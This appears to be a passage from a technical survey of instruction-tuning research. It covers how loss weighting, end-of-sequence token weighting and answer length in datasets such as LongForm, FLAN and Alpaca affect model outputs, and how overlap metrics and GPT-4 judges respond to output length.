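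Some recent models use both methods or something in between. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a first stage of instruction tuning that weights tokens equally and a second that weights conversations equally, so that long outputs dominate less. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), where training examples differ in length by a factor of up to 100, the developers chose a weighting between the two because averaging over tokens lets long examples dominate, while averaging over examples "encourages brevity". Their reasoning agrees with what happened when Sutawika and colleagues removed the normalization from BLOOMZ.

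Developers can also change the weighting without meaning to. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for instruction tuning, traces one such case to a widely used software library. When a batch of examples does not fit into memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the results. If it averages the loss within each piece, and each piece holds one example, every example gets the same weight. If the whole batch fits into memory, every token gets the same weight. A setting that should only affect memory use therefore changed the effective task mix. The developers fixed this by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. Two studies that use the same collection may thus have trained on different mixes, and readers could not tell from the description of the data alone.

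### Training on the request as well as the answer

Other researchers have changed the loss differently, by also training the model to predict the request. This could help especially with short-answer data, because a one-word answer to a question about a long article provides almost no training in producing text by itself.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight of request tokens from 0, the usual setting, to 1, where they count as much as answer tokens. They needed a short-answer dataset that was otherwise similar to a long-answer one, so they reversed the long-answer examples, making the long answer part of the request and the original question the new answer. This reduced the average answer from 163 tokens to 15. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on each version.

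With the short-answer data, scores on two benchmarks of longer writing rose steadily with the weight on the request, by up to about 20 percentage points, and outputs generally became longer. Scores on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks rose by less than two points, mostly at small weights. With the original long-answer data, the weight made no clear difference.

This is limited evidence about collections such as P3 because of how the short answers were made. In the reversed examples, the request contains the original long answer, so a model that trains on the request still trains on well-written long answers, though they appear in the request instead of the reply. Requests in an academic collection contain news articles, reviews and multiple-choice options, which would be less useful as examples of a good reply.

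Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to the academic case in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. They trained Llama-2-7B on several datasets, once with the loss on the answer only and once with the loss on both the instruction and the answer. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The first three datasets in the table each have 13,533 examples selected from FLAN V2 and Dolly, a smaller collection of human-written requests and answers. LIMA has 1,030 hand-picked examples, mostly with long answers.

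| Training data | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate, loss on answer only | Win rate, loss on request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for MMLU | 8 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| Selection for TyDi QA | 25 | 5.12% | 10.10% |
| Selection for BIG-Bench Hard | 61 | 36.20% | 44.15% |
| LIMA | 443 | 33.06% | 32.94% |

Training on the request doubled the win rate for the two datasets with the shortest answers and made no difference for LIMA. The choice of data had a much larger effect: switching from the MMLU selection to the BIG-Bench Hard selection raised the win rate by almost 32 points, although both came from the same two collections and contained the same number of examples. The selections differ in more than answer length, so length may not explain the whole increase.

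Shi, Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from the new loss to less overfitting rather than longer answers, since training on the request did not consistently lengthen the output. Their models reproduced the training answers less closely and predicted new instruction data better. The method can therefore improve a model trained on short answers without making it write more, so it does not directly fix BLOOMZ's problem.

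Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave requests and answers separate weights in the training loss, each between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, from five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of weights. The usual pair, 0 for the request and 1 for the answer, never gave the best average over their five benchmarks. The best pair for each model and dataset improved the average by a relative 6.55%. Setting both weights to 1 was best for only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset.

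Part of that 6.55% comes from picking the best of 35 results on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. For one model, Mistral-7B trained on the Tülu 2 mixture, the best combination gave the request zero weight and the answer a weight below 1. This only multiplies the usual loss by a constant, so it doesn't change what the model learns to imitate, yet the score was still 1.57% higher. The study also found that higher request weights tended to work better for datasets with long answers relative to their requests, whereas the two studies from 2024 found that training on the request helped mainly when answers were short. This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only three datasets, none made up mostly of labels.

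### Weighting the end-of-sequence token

If early stopping is the problem, the most direct change to the loss is to adjust the weight of the end-of-sequence token. Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, but for the opposite purpose, because they needed summaries at Booking.com to fit into a limited space on a screen. They point out that in a summary of a few hundred tokens, the end-of-sequence token is only one term in the average loss, so the model gets little training in when to stop. They therefore multiplied the loss on that token by a factor $W$.

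Llama-2-7B was trained on news summaries of at most 250 characters. With $W = 1$, the usual loss, 7.6% of its summaries were too long. With $W = 10$, the share fell to 1.8%, and the overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed. With $W = 1000$, no summary was too long, but the ROUGE-2 score fell from 17.3 to 12.2.

BLOOMZ had the reverse imbalance. When an answer is one token long, the end-of-sequence token is half of what the model is trained to output, and length normalization gave that answer as much weight as a long one. A value of $W$ below 1 for short answers might therefore reduce early stopping while leaving the labels at full weight. Stergiadis and colleagues tested only values of 1 and above.

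*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of medical reports, suggests that training less on the end-of-sequence token could backfire. Versions of a model not trained on this token gave it little probability even where the reference report ended. On one of two datasets of chest X-ray reports, adding the token to the loss at normal weight made the model less likely to write too little, and a higher weight brought the average length close to that of the references. On the other dataset, a higher weight reduced the number of overlong reports, but too high a weight made the reports too short. When the training answers are the right length for the task, learning when to stop can correct both overlong and overly short outputs. The answers in xP3 were the right length for most of its own tasks, but not for translating a legal document.

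## LongForm and FLAN compared on writing tasks

BLOOMZ's training data contained few long answers, and other academic collections have the same gap. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) counted the tasks whose answers are in English and average more than 50 words. They found 12 among the 1,613 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions (0.7%) and 7 among the 1,762 in BIG-bench (0.4%), a large collaborative set of tests for language models.

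Counting tasks doesn't measure how much text each one contributes. A task with 50 examples counts the same as one with 50,000, and answer length is ignored. Suppose all 1,613 tasks supply 100 examples each, with answers that average 100 words in the 12 long tasks and 5 words in the rest. The long tasks then make up 0.7% of the examples but 13% of the answer words, which is roughly their weight in training if every token counts equally.

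Fifty words is only a short paragraph, so a task can pass the threshold without requiring anything like an essay. The long tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions include writing poems, summarizing news and describing the contents of a table. The threshold also excludes a task whose answers average 40 words, even if some of them run to several paragraphs.

### Writing requests for existing texts

Paying people to write thousands of long answers is expensive. Köksal and colleagues started instead from texts that people had already written and had a language model supply the missing requests. They call the method reverse instructions:

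1. Choose the texts. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and 10,000 pages from C4, a large collection of web text. To avoid junk, they considered only web pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. They then sorted these pages into 10,000 clusters by similarity and kept the most central page of each, so that news articles would not crowd out everything else.
2. Generate the requests. They showed each text to a version of GPT-3 and asked what instruction it could be the answer to. Half the prompts asked for a formal instruction, 30% for an informal message to a chatbot and 20% for a search query.
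3. Add length hints. To 4,755 of the 15,000 requests they attached a phrase that fits the text, such as "Respond in 5 sentences", "Respond briefly" or "Respond in detail".

The model is then trained as usual to produce the human-written text when given the request. For a passage about the African qualifying round for the 2006 football World Cup, GPT-3 wrote "Explain the 2006 FIFA World Cup qualification process." The request is sensible, but the passage answers only part of it.

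Crowdworkers judged 97 of 100 sampled requests relevant to their texts. The researchers also looked for failures. In one, the request "Can you tell me if Scotland exists?" was paired with three unrelated sentences from a blog about video games. More often, the text was a news article with far more detail than the question called for. The researchers warn that such pairs can teach a model to answer simple questions at length, which is the opposite of BLOOMZ's problem.

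They completed the collection, later named LongForm-C, with questions and answers from websites and with academic tasks that have long answers:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Web pages (C4), with generated requests | 10,000 |
| Wikipedia, with generated requests | 5,000 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 4,380 |
| WikiHow guides | 2,500 |
| Ten tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions | 3,684 |
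| Grammar correction | 1,203 |
| Two tasks from BIG-bench | 600 |
| Emails from the company Enron, written from their subject lines | 372 |
| Total | 27,739 |

LongForm's web pages average 408 words, but its Wikipedia passages average only 57, just above the 50-word threshold. The Wikipedia passages make up a third of the reverse-instruction examples.

### Recipes, explanations and stories

Köksal and colleagues trained several base models on 23,652 of these examples and tested them on three kinds of writing that the collection leaves out. The models had to write a recipe from a list of ingredients, a story from a prompt on Reddit, and an answer to a question from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. Each kind had 250 test items.

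Three of the comparison models, T0++, Tk-Instruct and FLAN-T5, are versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5 base model that other researchers had trained on academic collections. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets, and FLAN-T5 learned from more than 14 million examples. OPT-30B is an untuned base model. Alpaca is LLaMA-7B trained on requests and answers that a language model generated. The scores are METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text, out of 100.

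| Model | Parameters | Recipes | ELI5 | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B, untuned | 30 billion | 18.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 18.7 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 12.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | 20.9 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 19.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| LongForm-T5 | 3 billion | 20.2 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
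| LongForm-OPT | 6.7 billion | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| LongForm-LLaMA | 7 billion | 21.7 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 19.7 |

On average, FLAN-T5 and T0++ scored slightly below OPT-30B, which had no instruction tuning. They trailed it only on ELI5, where they scored less than a third as high. On recipes they matched or beat it, though FLAN-T5 had an advantage because its training data included the recipe dataset. On stories both scored much higher, perhaps because OPT-30B didn't treat the prompts as requests.

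Results on held-out examples from LongForm-C follow a similar pattern. FLAN-T5 scored 4.1 on web pages and 5.8 on Stack Exchange answers, while the untuned OPT-30B scored 14.2 and 14.4. On grammar correction, FLAN-T5 scored 70.8 and OPT-30B scored 16.8, because the correct output is nearly a copy of the input and FLAN-T5 followed the instruction. The academic models scored below OPT-30B mostly on tasks that required explaining something in prose.

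Köksal and colleagues write that their models beat the others on all three tasks, but the table has exceptions. LongForm-OPT has the second-lowest recipe score, and LongForm-T5 scores below Alpaca on stories. LongForm-T5 is the fairest match for FLAN-T5 and T0++ because all three are T5 models. It did no better than FLAN-T5 on recipes and hardly better than T0++ on stories, so nearly all of its lead comes from ELI5. Part of that lead may come from training on Stack Exchange answers, which resemble ELI5 answers.

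### How length moves an overlap score

METEOR combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference text, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the model produced. In its original form the main term is

$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}$$

METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision. If the reference is 200 words long, a 20-word answer in which every word matches has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so it scores 11 out of 100. A rambling 200-word answer in which only a quarter of the words match scores 25. METEOR also deducts up to half the score when the matching words are scattered, but even with the full deduction the rambling answer scores 12.5, still more than the short one.

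When recall is low, the formula gives roughly 1.1 times the recall, almost regardless of precision. FLAN-T5's score of 3.5 on ELI5 therefore means it produced only about 3% to 6% of the words in a typical reference answer. It probably replied with a phrase or a short sentence.

Other overlap metrics also depend on length, though less strongly. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) measured the effect on ELI5 in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They cut off their own system's answers at different points and computed ROUGE-L for what remained. In a second version, they repeated the shortened text until it was as long as the original answer.

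| Average length kept (tokens) | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, repeated to full length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The same system, giving the same answers, gained 7 points from length alone. More than two thirds of the gain came between 18 and 56 tokens, roughly the difference between a sentence and a short paragraph. Repetition added little, so the longer answers scored better because they contained more of the words in the references.

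Those extra words do not necessarily make a good answer. An answer that repeated the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions, higher than two published question-answering systems. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet volunteers who compared the system's answers with human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

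The choice of metric changes some of the LongForm results. On ROUGE-L, which in its common form balances precision and recall, FLAN-T5 and T0++ average 14.5 and 14.4 across the three writing tasks, ahead of OPT-30B at 11.6. Alpaca also scores slightly higher than LongForm-LLaMA on ROUGE-L, 22.1 to 21.6, but is 5 points behind on METEOR. Both models are based on LLaMA-7B, but their outputs seem to differ in length. For a prompt about heroes who overthrow an evil overlord and then realize they can't run a government, Alpaca wrote 85 words and LongForm-LLaMA wrote 205.

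It is fair to give a story a low score for being too short, since someone who asks for a story wants more than a sentence. But a low METEOR score doesn't show whether a model only stopped too early or would have written badly if it had continued. Köksal and colleagues did not force the academic models to keep writing, although BLOOMZ's developers did this with theirs.

### The same base model with different training data

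The models in the first comparison differ in size and pretraining as well as in instruction data. In a later version of the paper, Köksal and colleagues removed the differences in size and pretraining by training three versions of the same base model, one on LongForm-C, one on a sample of the FLAN Collection, and one on both together. They repeated this for three base models of about 7 billion parameters each. The writing score is the average METEOR on recipes, ELI5 and stories. The MMLU score is accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, with five worked examples in the prompt.

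| Base model | Training data | Writing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | FLAN | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| | LongForm-C | 19.7 | 35.2 |
| | Both | 16.5 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | FLAN | 13.3 | 43.5 |
| | LongForm-C | 19.3 | 44.7 |
| | Both | 17.8 | 46.2 |
| Mistral 7B | FLAN | 18.9 | 57.7 |
| | LongForm-C | 22.0 | 58.8 |
| | Both | 19.4 | 58.3 |

Tuning LLaMA-7B on LongForm instead of FLAN more than doubled its writing score and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.4 points. Both versions started from the same base model, so a weak base model cannot explain the difference in writing. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have picked FLAN without knowing that it led to a much lower writing score.

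On LLaMA-7B, the model trained on both collections scored 7.4 points higher on writing than the one trained on FLAN alone, but 3.2 points lower than the one trained on LongForm-C alone. It also had the best MMLU score. LLaMA-2 shows the same pattern with smaller differences.

### How much of the gap comes from longer tasks

FLAN and LongForm-C differ in more than answer length, since most of LongForm-C is ordinary prose from the web. To see which parts of LongForm-C mattered, Köksal and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of it. The example counts below include the small share held out for validation and testing.

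| Training data | Examples | Writing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tasks and emails only | 5,859 | 13.6 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus Stack Exchange and WikiHow | 12,739 | 18.6 | 35.0 |
| The same, plus reverse instructions | 20,859 | 19.9 | 35.5 |
| All of LongForm-C | 27,739 | 19.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the most useful for judging the effect of task mix. Its examples come largely from the same kind of source as FLAN, and partly from the same collection, but the researchers chose them for their long outputs. A model trained on them scores 13.6, which is 4.5 points above FLAN and about 42% of the gap. The other 6.1 points appear only when the training data includes the web texts.

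Even the 4.5 points may not be due to length alone. The academic subset includes story-writing tasks, so it is closer to the test than most of FLAN. It is also small and fairly uniform, so training on it is less likely to push the model towards other formats. But some of its tasks, such as grammar correction, give the model little practice in writing at length, so a better selection might have closed more of the gap.

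The web texts could help because they are longer, more numerous, or more like the answers a person would want. Where the requests came from seems to matter less. Stack Exchange and WikiHow, which have their own questions, added 5.0 points with 6,880 examples, and reverse instructions added 6.3 with 15,000. Köksal and colleagues call the second improvement substantially better, but it is 1.3 points larger and used more than twice as many examples.

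A cleaner test would train a model on the LongForm requests with every answer cut to its first sentence. If that model scored like the one trained on FLAN, answer length would be the main cause. Without that experiment, the best evidence on the competing explanations comes from later datasets built in a similar way.

### Later datasets built from existing texts

Size is the easiest explanation to rule out. FLAN-T5 had trained on about 600 times as many examples as the LongForm models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, also measured how much LLaMA-7B gains from more data of a given kind. They had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model and fitted the win rate $w$ to the number of training examples $N$:

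$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

The slope $\alpha$, which measures how much the win rate rose as data was added, was 0.22 for FLAN V2 and 6.95 for the paper's own dataset. A tenfold increase in data therefore raised the win rate about 30 times as much with the paper's dataset as with FLAN, so it is unlikely that FLAN was simply too small.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" (Li et al., 2023) describes a dataset that closely resembles LongForm. Li et al. trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict a request from its answer, then used it to generate requests for 502,133 segments of web pages. A model trained on the same pairs to answer requests rated each new pair from 1 to 5. After a second round of rating with an improved model, 41,821 pairs had the top rating.

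Training on the unrated pairs did not improve LLaMA-7B, however many the researchers used, but training on the top-rated pairs did. The average answer had 1,722 characters in the full set and 1,663 in the top-rated one, so long answers alone were not enough to improve the model. Köksal and colleagues had succeeded without such a filter, possibly because they had chosen their web pages more carefully and used a much stronger model to write the requests.

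Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, added a step after generating a request for a web text: a chat model rewrote the text as a direct answer to the request, keeping the facts. They compared the result with other datasets by training Llama-2-7B on 12,800 examples of each, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate |
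|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (requests and answers from GPT-3) | 37 | 65.1% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 (generated requests, answers from GPT-4) | 163 | 71.2% |
| Open Orca (FLAN tasks, answers from GPT-4) | 181 | 74.2% |
| ShareGPT (users' conversations with ChatGPT) | 318 | 72.7% |
| Li and colleagues' filtered web texts | 442 | 70.8% |
| Filtered web texts from another corpus | 499 | 71.7% |
| The same web texts, rewritten | 468 | 74.4% |

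Open Orca uses FLAN's tasks, with added prompts to elicit reasoning, but replaces the short answers with longer ones from GPT-4. With those answers, training on academic tasks worked as well as training on real conversations or the best web data. So FLAN's requests don't necessarily stop a model from answering well, and the short answers look like a larger part of the problem.

The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-4's answers are better as well as longer, and the researchers did not test FLAN's original answers under the same conditions. They also added the 3,200 human-written pairs, with answers averaging 273 tokens, to every dataset, so no model was trained on academic tasks alone. The requests themselves seem to matter somewhat. In a separate test, the researchers had one chat model answer the requests from every dataset. The FLAN requests produced a comparatively weak model, which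 the researchers think may be due to limited and repetitive task types.

The table shows no clear benefit from making answers longer than about 160 tokens, even though judges like GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers. Rewriting the web texts made them slightly shorter and raised the win rate by 2.7 points. With Llama-2-70B, the researchers also had the chat model answer the requests without seeing the web texts. Its answers were longer, averaging 567 tokens, but the model trained on them won 87.6% of comparisons, while one trained on the same number of rewritten texts won 90.2%. If a dataset's answers are already a few paragraphs long, making them more relevant seems to help more than making them longer.

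*HSS-Synth* (2026), which generates training data for the humanities and social sciences, filters out mismatched pairs by having a model answer each generated request. It keeps the pair only if that answer agrees with the original document on the main points. This check would probably catch the request about Scotland.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) started with about 18 million real user queries instead of documents. They turned the queries into templates, matched the templates to documents that could answer them, and extracted more than a billion question-and-answer pairs, with at least 80% of each answer copied from the document. Models they trained from scratch on such pairs did better on three tests of free-form answers than models trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary documents. This is evidence that the method works at a much larger scale,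 but it is little evidence about long answers, because each document yields about three pairs that together are no longer than the document itself.

In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) applied reverse instructions to stories, books and web texts of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 words. GPT-4 wrote a request for each text, with about ten constraints on content and style. They then fine-tuned the already instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of these request-text pairs. Asked for 5,000 tokens, the original model wrote about 1,100 and the fine-tuned model wrote about 4,800.

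Human readers judged 30 of the new outputs and found that they fully met 67% of the constraints and partly met another 17%. The readers also complained of inconsistent plots and missing endings. Pham and colleagues attribute the missing endings to their training texts, many of which they had cut off to save computing time. The share of outputs that repeated some five-word sequence at least three times rose from 12% to 29%, though longer texts have more room for repetition. The new outputs were much longer, but the readers did not rate the original model's outputs, so the experiment does not clearly show whether quality rose or fell.

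### Why the gap shrinks with a better base model

Köksal and colleagues say that LongForm-C helps stronger base models even more. This is true on MMLU, where LongForm-C went from slightly worse than FLAN to slightly better. On writing tasks, however, its lead over FLAN shrank from 10.6 points with LLaMA-7B to 6.0 with LLaMA-2 and 3.1 with Mistral. This is mainly because models trained on FLAN improved by 9.8 points between LLaMA-7B and Mistral, while those trained on LongForm-C improved by 2.3. For LLaMA-7B trained on FLAN, switching the base model to Mistral therefore helped about as much as switching the data to LongForm-C.

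A stronger base model may be better at distinguishing types of requests, so it could learn from FLAN to answer classification tasks in one word and still write more when asked for a story. Wei and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning hurt small models but helped large ones, though the three models here are nearly the same size and differ mainly in their pretraining. A stronger model may also have seen more questions with full answers during pretraining, and so depend less on the instruction data to learn what an answer looks like.

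The metric may account for part of the convergence, because even excellent answers get modest overlap scores. In Krishna and colleagues' test, human answers scored only 21.2 ROUGE-L against each other. ROUGE-L and METEOR scores are not interchangeable, but if METEOR has a similar practical limit, the models trained on LongForm-C had little room to improve and the others could catch up. Such a limit would also hide real differences in quality between Mistral's two versions. It would not explain how the FLAN version doubled LLaMA-7B's score, because that required producing far more of the words in the reference texts.

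Adding LongForm-C to FLAN raised Mistral's writing score by only 0.5 points, compared with 7.4 for LLaMA-7B. With 750 test items and randomly sampled outputs, a half-point gain could easily be due to chance.

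## Twelve instruction datasets tested on one base model

LongForm and FLAN differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of answer length. Wang and colleagues compared twelve datasets in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which makes it possible to look for a pattern. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA-13B on each dataset, using the same settings and two passes through the data. The datasets range from 15,000 to 210,000 examples.

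The researchers tested the models on open-ended requests using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions from five earlier test sets. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives each model's win rate and its accuracy on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt. The numbers in parentheses are ranks, from lowest to highest.

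| Dataset | Who or what wrote the answers | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 23.6 (1) | 8.4% (5) | 46.4 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 (2) | 5.0% (3) | 30.4 |
| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 31.2 (3) | 3.2% (1) | 50.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Academic datasets | 38.7 (4) | 4.2% (2) | 49.7 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, talking to itself | 52.8 (5) | 21.9% (8.5) | 43.7 |
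| CoT | Academic datasets, with written-out reasoning | 53.2 (6) | 6.0% (4) | 44.2 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 64.6 (7) | 21.9% (8.5) | 45.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 67.8 (8) | 15.8% (7) | 42.5 |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 91.3 (9) | 13.7% (6) | 45.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 (10) | 63.1% (11) | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced human writers | 212.5 (11) | 58.1% (10) | 43.3 |
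| ShareGPT | Chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 357.8 (12) | 70.5% (12) | 49.3 |

The number of examples does not explain the win rates. Open Assistant has about a third as many examples as the FLAN V2 sample, but the model trained on it won 18 times as often.

### How closely win rate follows answer length

The ranks give a simple measure of the relationship. For each dataset, let $d$ be the difference between its two ranks. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ datasets is

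$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ equals 1 if both columns have the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The squared rank differences add up to 55.5, so $\rho = 1 - 333/1716$, or about 0.81. The same calculation for LLaMA-7B, which the researchers trained on the same datasets, gives 0.80.

Much of this correlation comes from the three datasets with the longest answers, which have much higher win rates than the rest. Among the nine datasets whose answers average under 100 tokens, the correlation is only 0.55, which could easily be due to chance with so few datasets.

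Three datasets account for two thirds of the sum of squared differences. Unnatural Instructions has the shortest answers of all, but its model won more than twice as often as the FLAN V2 model, though its win rate of 8.4% is still poor. A language model generated its requests, so they do not have to follow the form of an existing academic dataset, and this variety may have helped. Baize also did better than expected from its answer length. Its examples are conversations with about three answers each, so the average answer length understates how much text each example contains.

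Dolly is an exception in the other direction. Its answers are about 40% longer than Alpaca's, but the model trained on it won less often. Dolly is the smallest of the twelve datasets, with 15,011 examples to Alpaca's 52,002. Also, a few long answers among many short ones can produce the same average as answers of uniform length.

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca provide the cleanest comparison because they contain the same requests, so the difference in their results must come from the answers. Replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's made them 2.5 times as long and raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. But GPT-4's answers are better as well as longer, and GPT-4 was also the judge. Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers and was also the opponent in the test, so a model that imitated it perfectly would win only about half the time.

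### Good exam scores from the weakest writers

FLAN V2 and Super-NaturalInstructions have the two lowest win rates and the two highest MMLU scores. Across all twelve datasets, however, win rate and MMLU are nearly uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.14. ShareGPT does well on both, with the highest win rate and the third-highest MMLU score.

Part of the academic datasets' advantage on MMLU probably comes from practice with the format. With no worked examples in the prompt, training on FLAN V2 raised LLaMA-13B's score by 8.3 points, from 42.3 to 50.6. With five worked examples, which show even the base model how to answer, the gain was 4.8 points.

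The academic datasets also did well on TyDi QA, which tests models in 11 languages on answering questions about a passage. LLaMA-13B scored 43.2 before instruction tuning, 50.2 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions and 47.2 after FLAN V2. Its score fell to 30.5 after training on ShareGPT and 23.5 after GPT4-Alpaca, both of which have long answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models forgot some of their other languages because many of the datasets contain little non-English text.

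The scoring method may also contribute. TyDi QA uses F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is two words long and the model puts it in a 20-word sentence, it scores only 18 out of 100. A model that has learned to write at length can therefore lose points even when it answers correctly, just as one that has learned to be brief loses points on essays.

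Models trained on the academic datasets did badly on programming problems, which require longer outputs. Untuned LLaMA-13B had an estimated 28.6% chance of solving a HumanEval problem within ten attempts. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions reduced this to 12.9% and FLAN V2 to 16.8%, while ShareGPT raised it to 34.1%. As with BLOOMZ-P3, a lack of code in the training data may explain the drops as much as the short answers do.

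One result from the 7B models comes closer to isolating the effect of output format. After training on Super-NaturalInstructions, LLaMA-7B scored 37.4 on BIG-Bench Hard when the prompt asked for the answer alone, up from 32.2 before training. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, its score fell from 33.0 to 3.3. The model could evidently still do many of the tasks, but not in the longer format. But the 13B model did poorly with both prompts, so format cannot explain every loss.

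### Whether the judge simply likes long answers

The win rates may partly reflect a preference by GPT-4 for length itself. Across the 13B models, the correlation between win rate and the average number of unique tokens in an answer is 0.96. Wang and colleagues built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but a linear fit to them explained 91% of the variance in GPT-4's win rates.

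These figures alone do not prove a bias toward long answers, since an answer that is far too short should lose. The datasets with the longest answers also came from strong chatbots or careful human writers, so length and quality rise together. The researchers doubt that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone.

Clearer evidence of bias comes from an experiment in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a test of unnecessary wordiness, summarizes the experiment.

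Wang and colleagues also asked 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 requests. The answers came from ChatGPT and three LLaMA models: 7B and 65B versions of Tülu, which Wang's team trained on a mixture of seven datasets, and a 65B model trained only on the human-written part of that mixture. None of these models is in the table, so the ratings are only a partial check and cannot confirm that people would also put FLAN V2 last.

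The raters mostly agreed with GPT-4, with one exception. On AlpacaEval, the small Tülu won 48.6% of comparisons and the 65B model trained on human-written data won 43.4%, but the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. They were told to accept an answer only if it addressed the request and contained no significant errors or repetition. A short, correct answer can meet that standard and still lose to a more detailed one, so the reversal may come from the raters judging acceptability while GPT-4 judged preference, as well as from GPT-4's bias.

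Judging such answers is difficult for people too. Two raters agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. When they chose the better of two answers, their agreement was only 0.72, with half a point counted when just one of them called a tie.

### Comparing answers of similar length

*Long Is More for Alignment* tested the objection more directly by training Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,002. The paper compared this model with three others: one trained on all of Alpaca, one on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest, and one on LIMA. GPT-4 preferred the longest-answer model's responses to those of all three. Against the LIMA model, that model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%.

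LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers, but the two models wrote answers of similar length. The win over LIMA therefore cannot come mainly from writing more. The models trained on all of Alpaca and on its top-rated examples did write less, so the researchers tried several ways to remove that difference:

- They forced these two models to write at least 150 tokens. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model, still preferred the model trained on the longest answers.
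- They repeated the comparison with Mistral 7B, which adjusts its length when the prompt asks for it. The model trained on all of Alpaca wrote 197 tokens on average when asked for several paragraphs, and the model trained on the longest answers wrote 184 without any such request. Both judges preferred the shorter answers from the second model.
- They asked people to compare the model trained on the longest answers with the one trained on all of Alpaca, and told them to ignore length. The model trained on the longest answers won 71.0% of 425 votes.

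The forced minimum is the weakest of these tests because it can make the text worse. The prompted comparison avoids that problem. The human votes do not depend on a model judge, but people may find it hard to ignore length even when told to.

The researchers also allowed their best Llama-2 model to write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. Its average answer became 38% longer, but its win rate fell slightly, from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is weak evidence that judges don't favor longer answers, because a higher limit affects only answers that would have reached the old one, and many of these were probably repetitive text that the model had failed to end. A judge could rate such text poorly and still prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one.

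Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version that compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, suggest that quality matters more than length. All results in the table are for Llama-2-7B.

| | All of Alpaca | 1,000 longest answers | 1,000 longest, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 2.74% | 3.16% | 6.00% |
| Average output length | 586 | 1,810 | 1,732 |

Tripling the output length raised the win rate by less than half a point. Having GPT-3.5 criticize and rewrite the 1,000 training answers almost doubled the win rate, while the outputs became slightly shorter.

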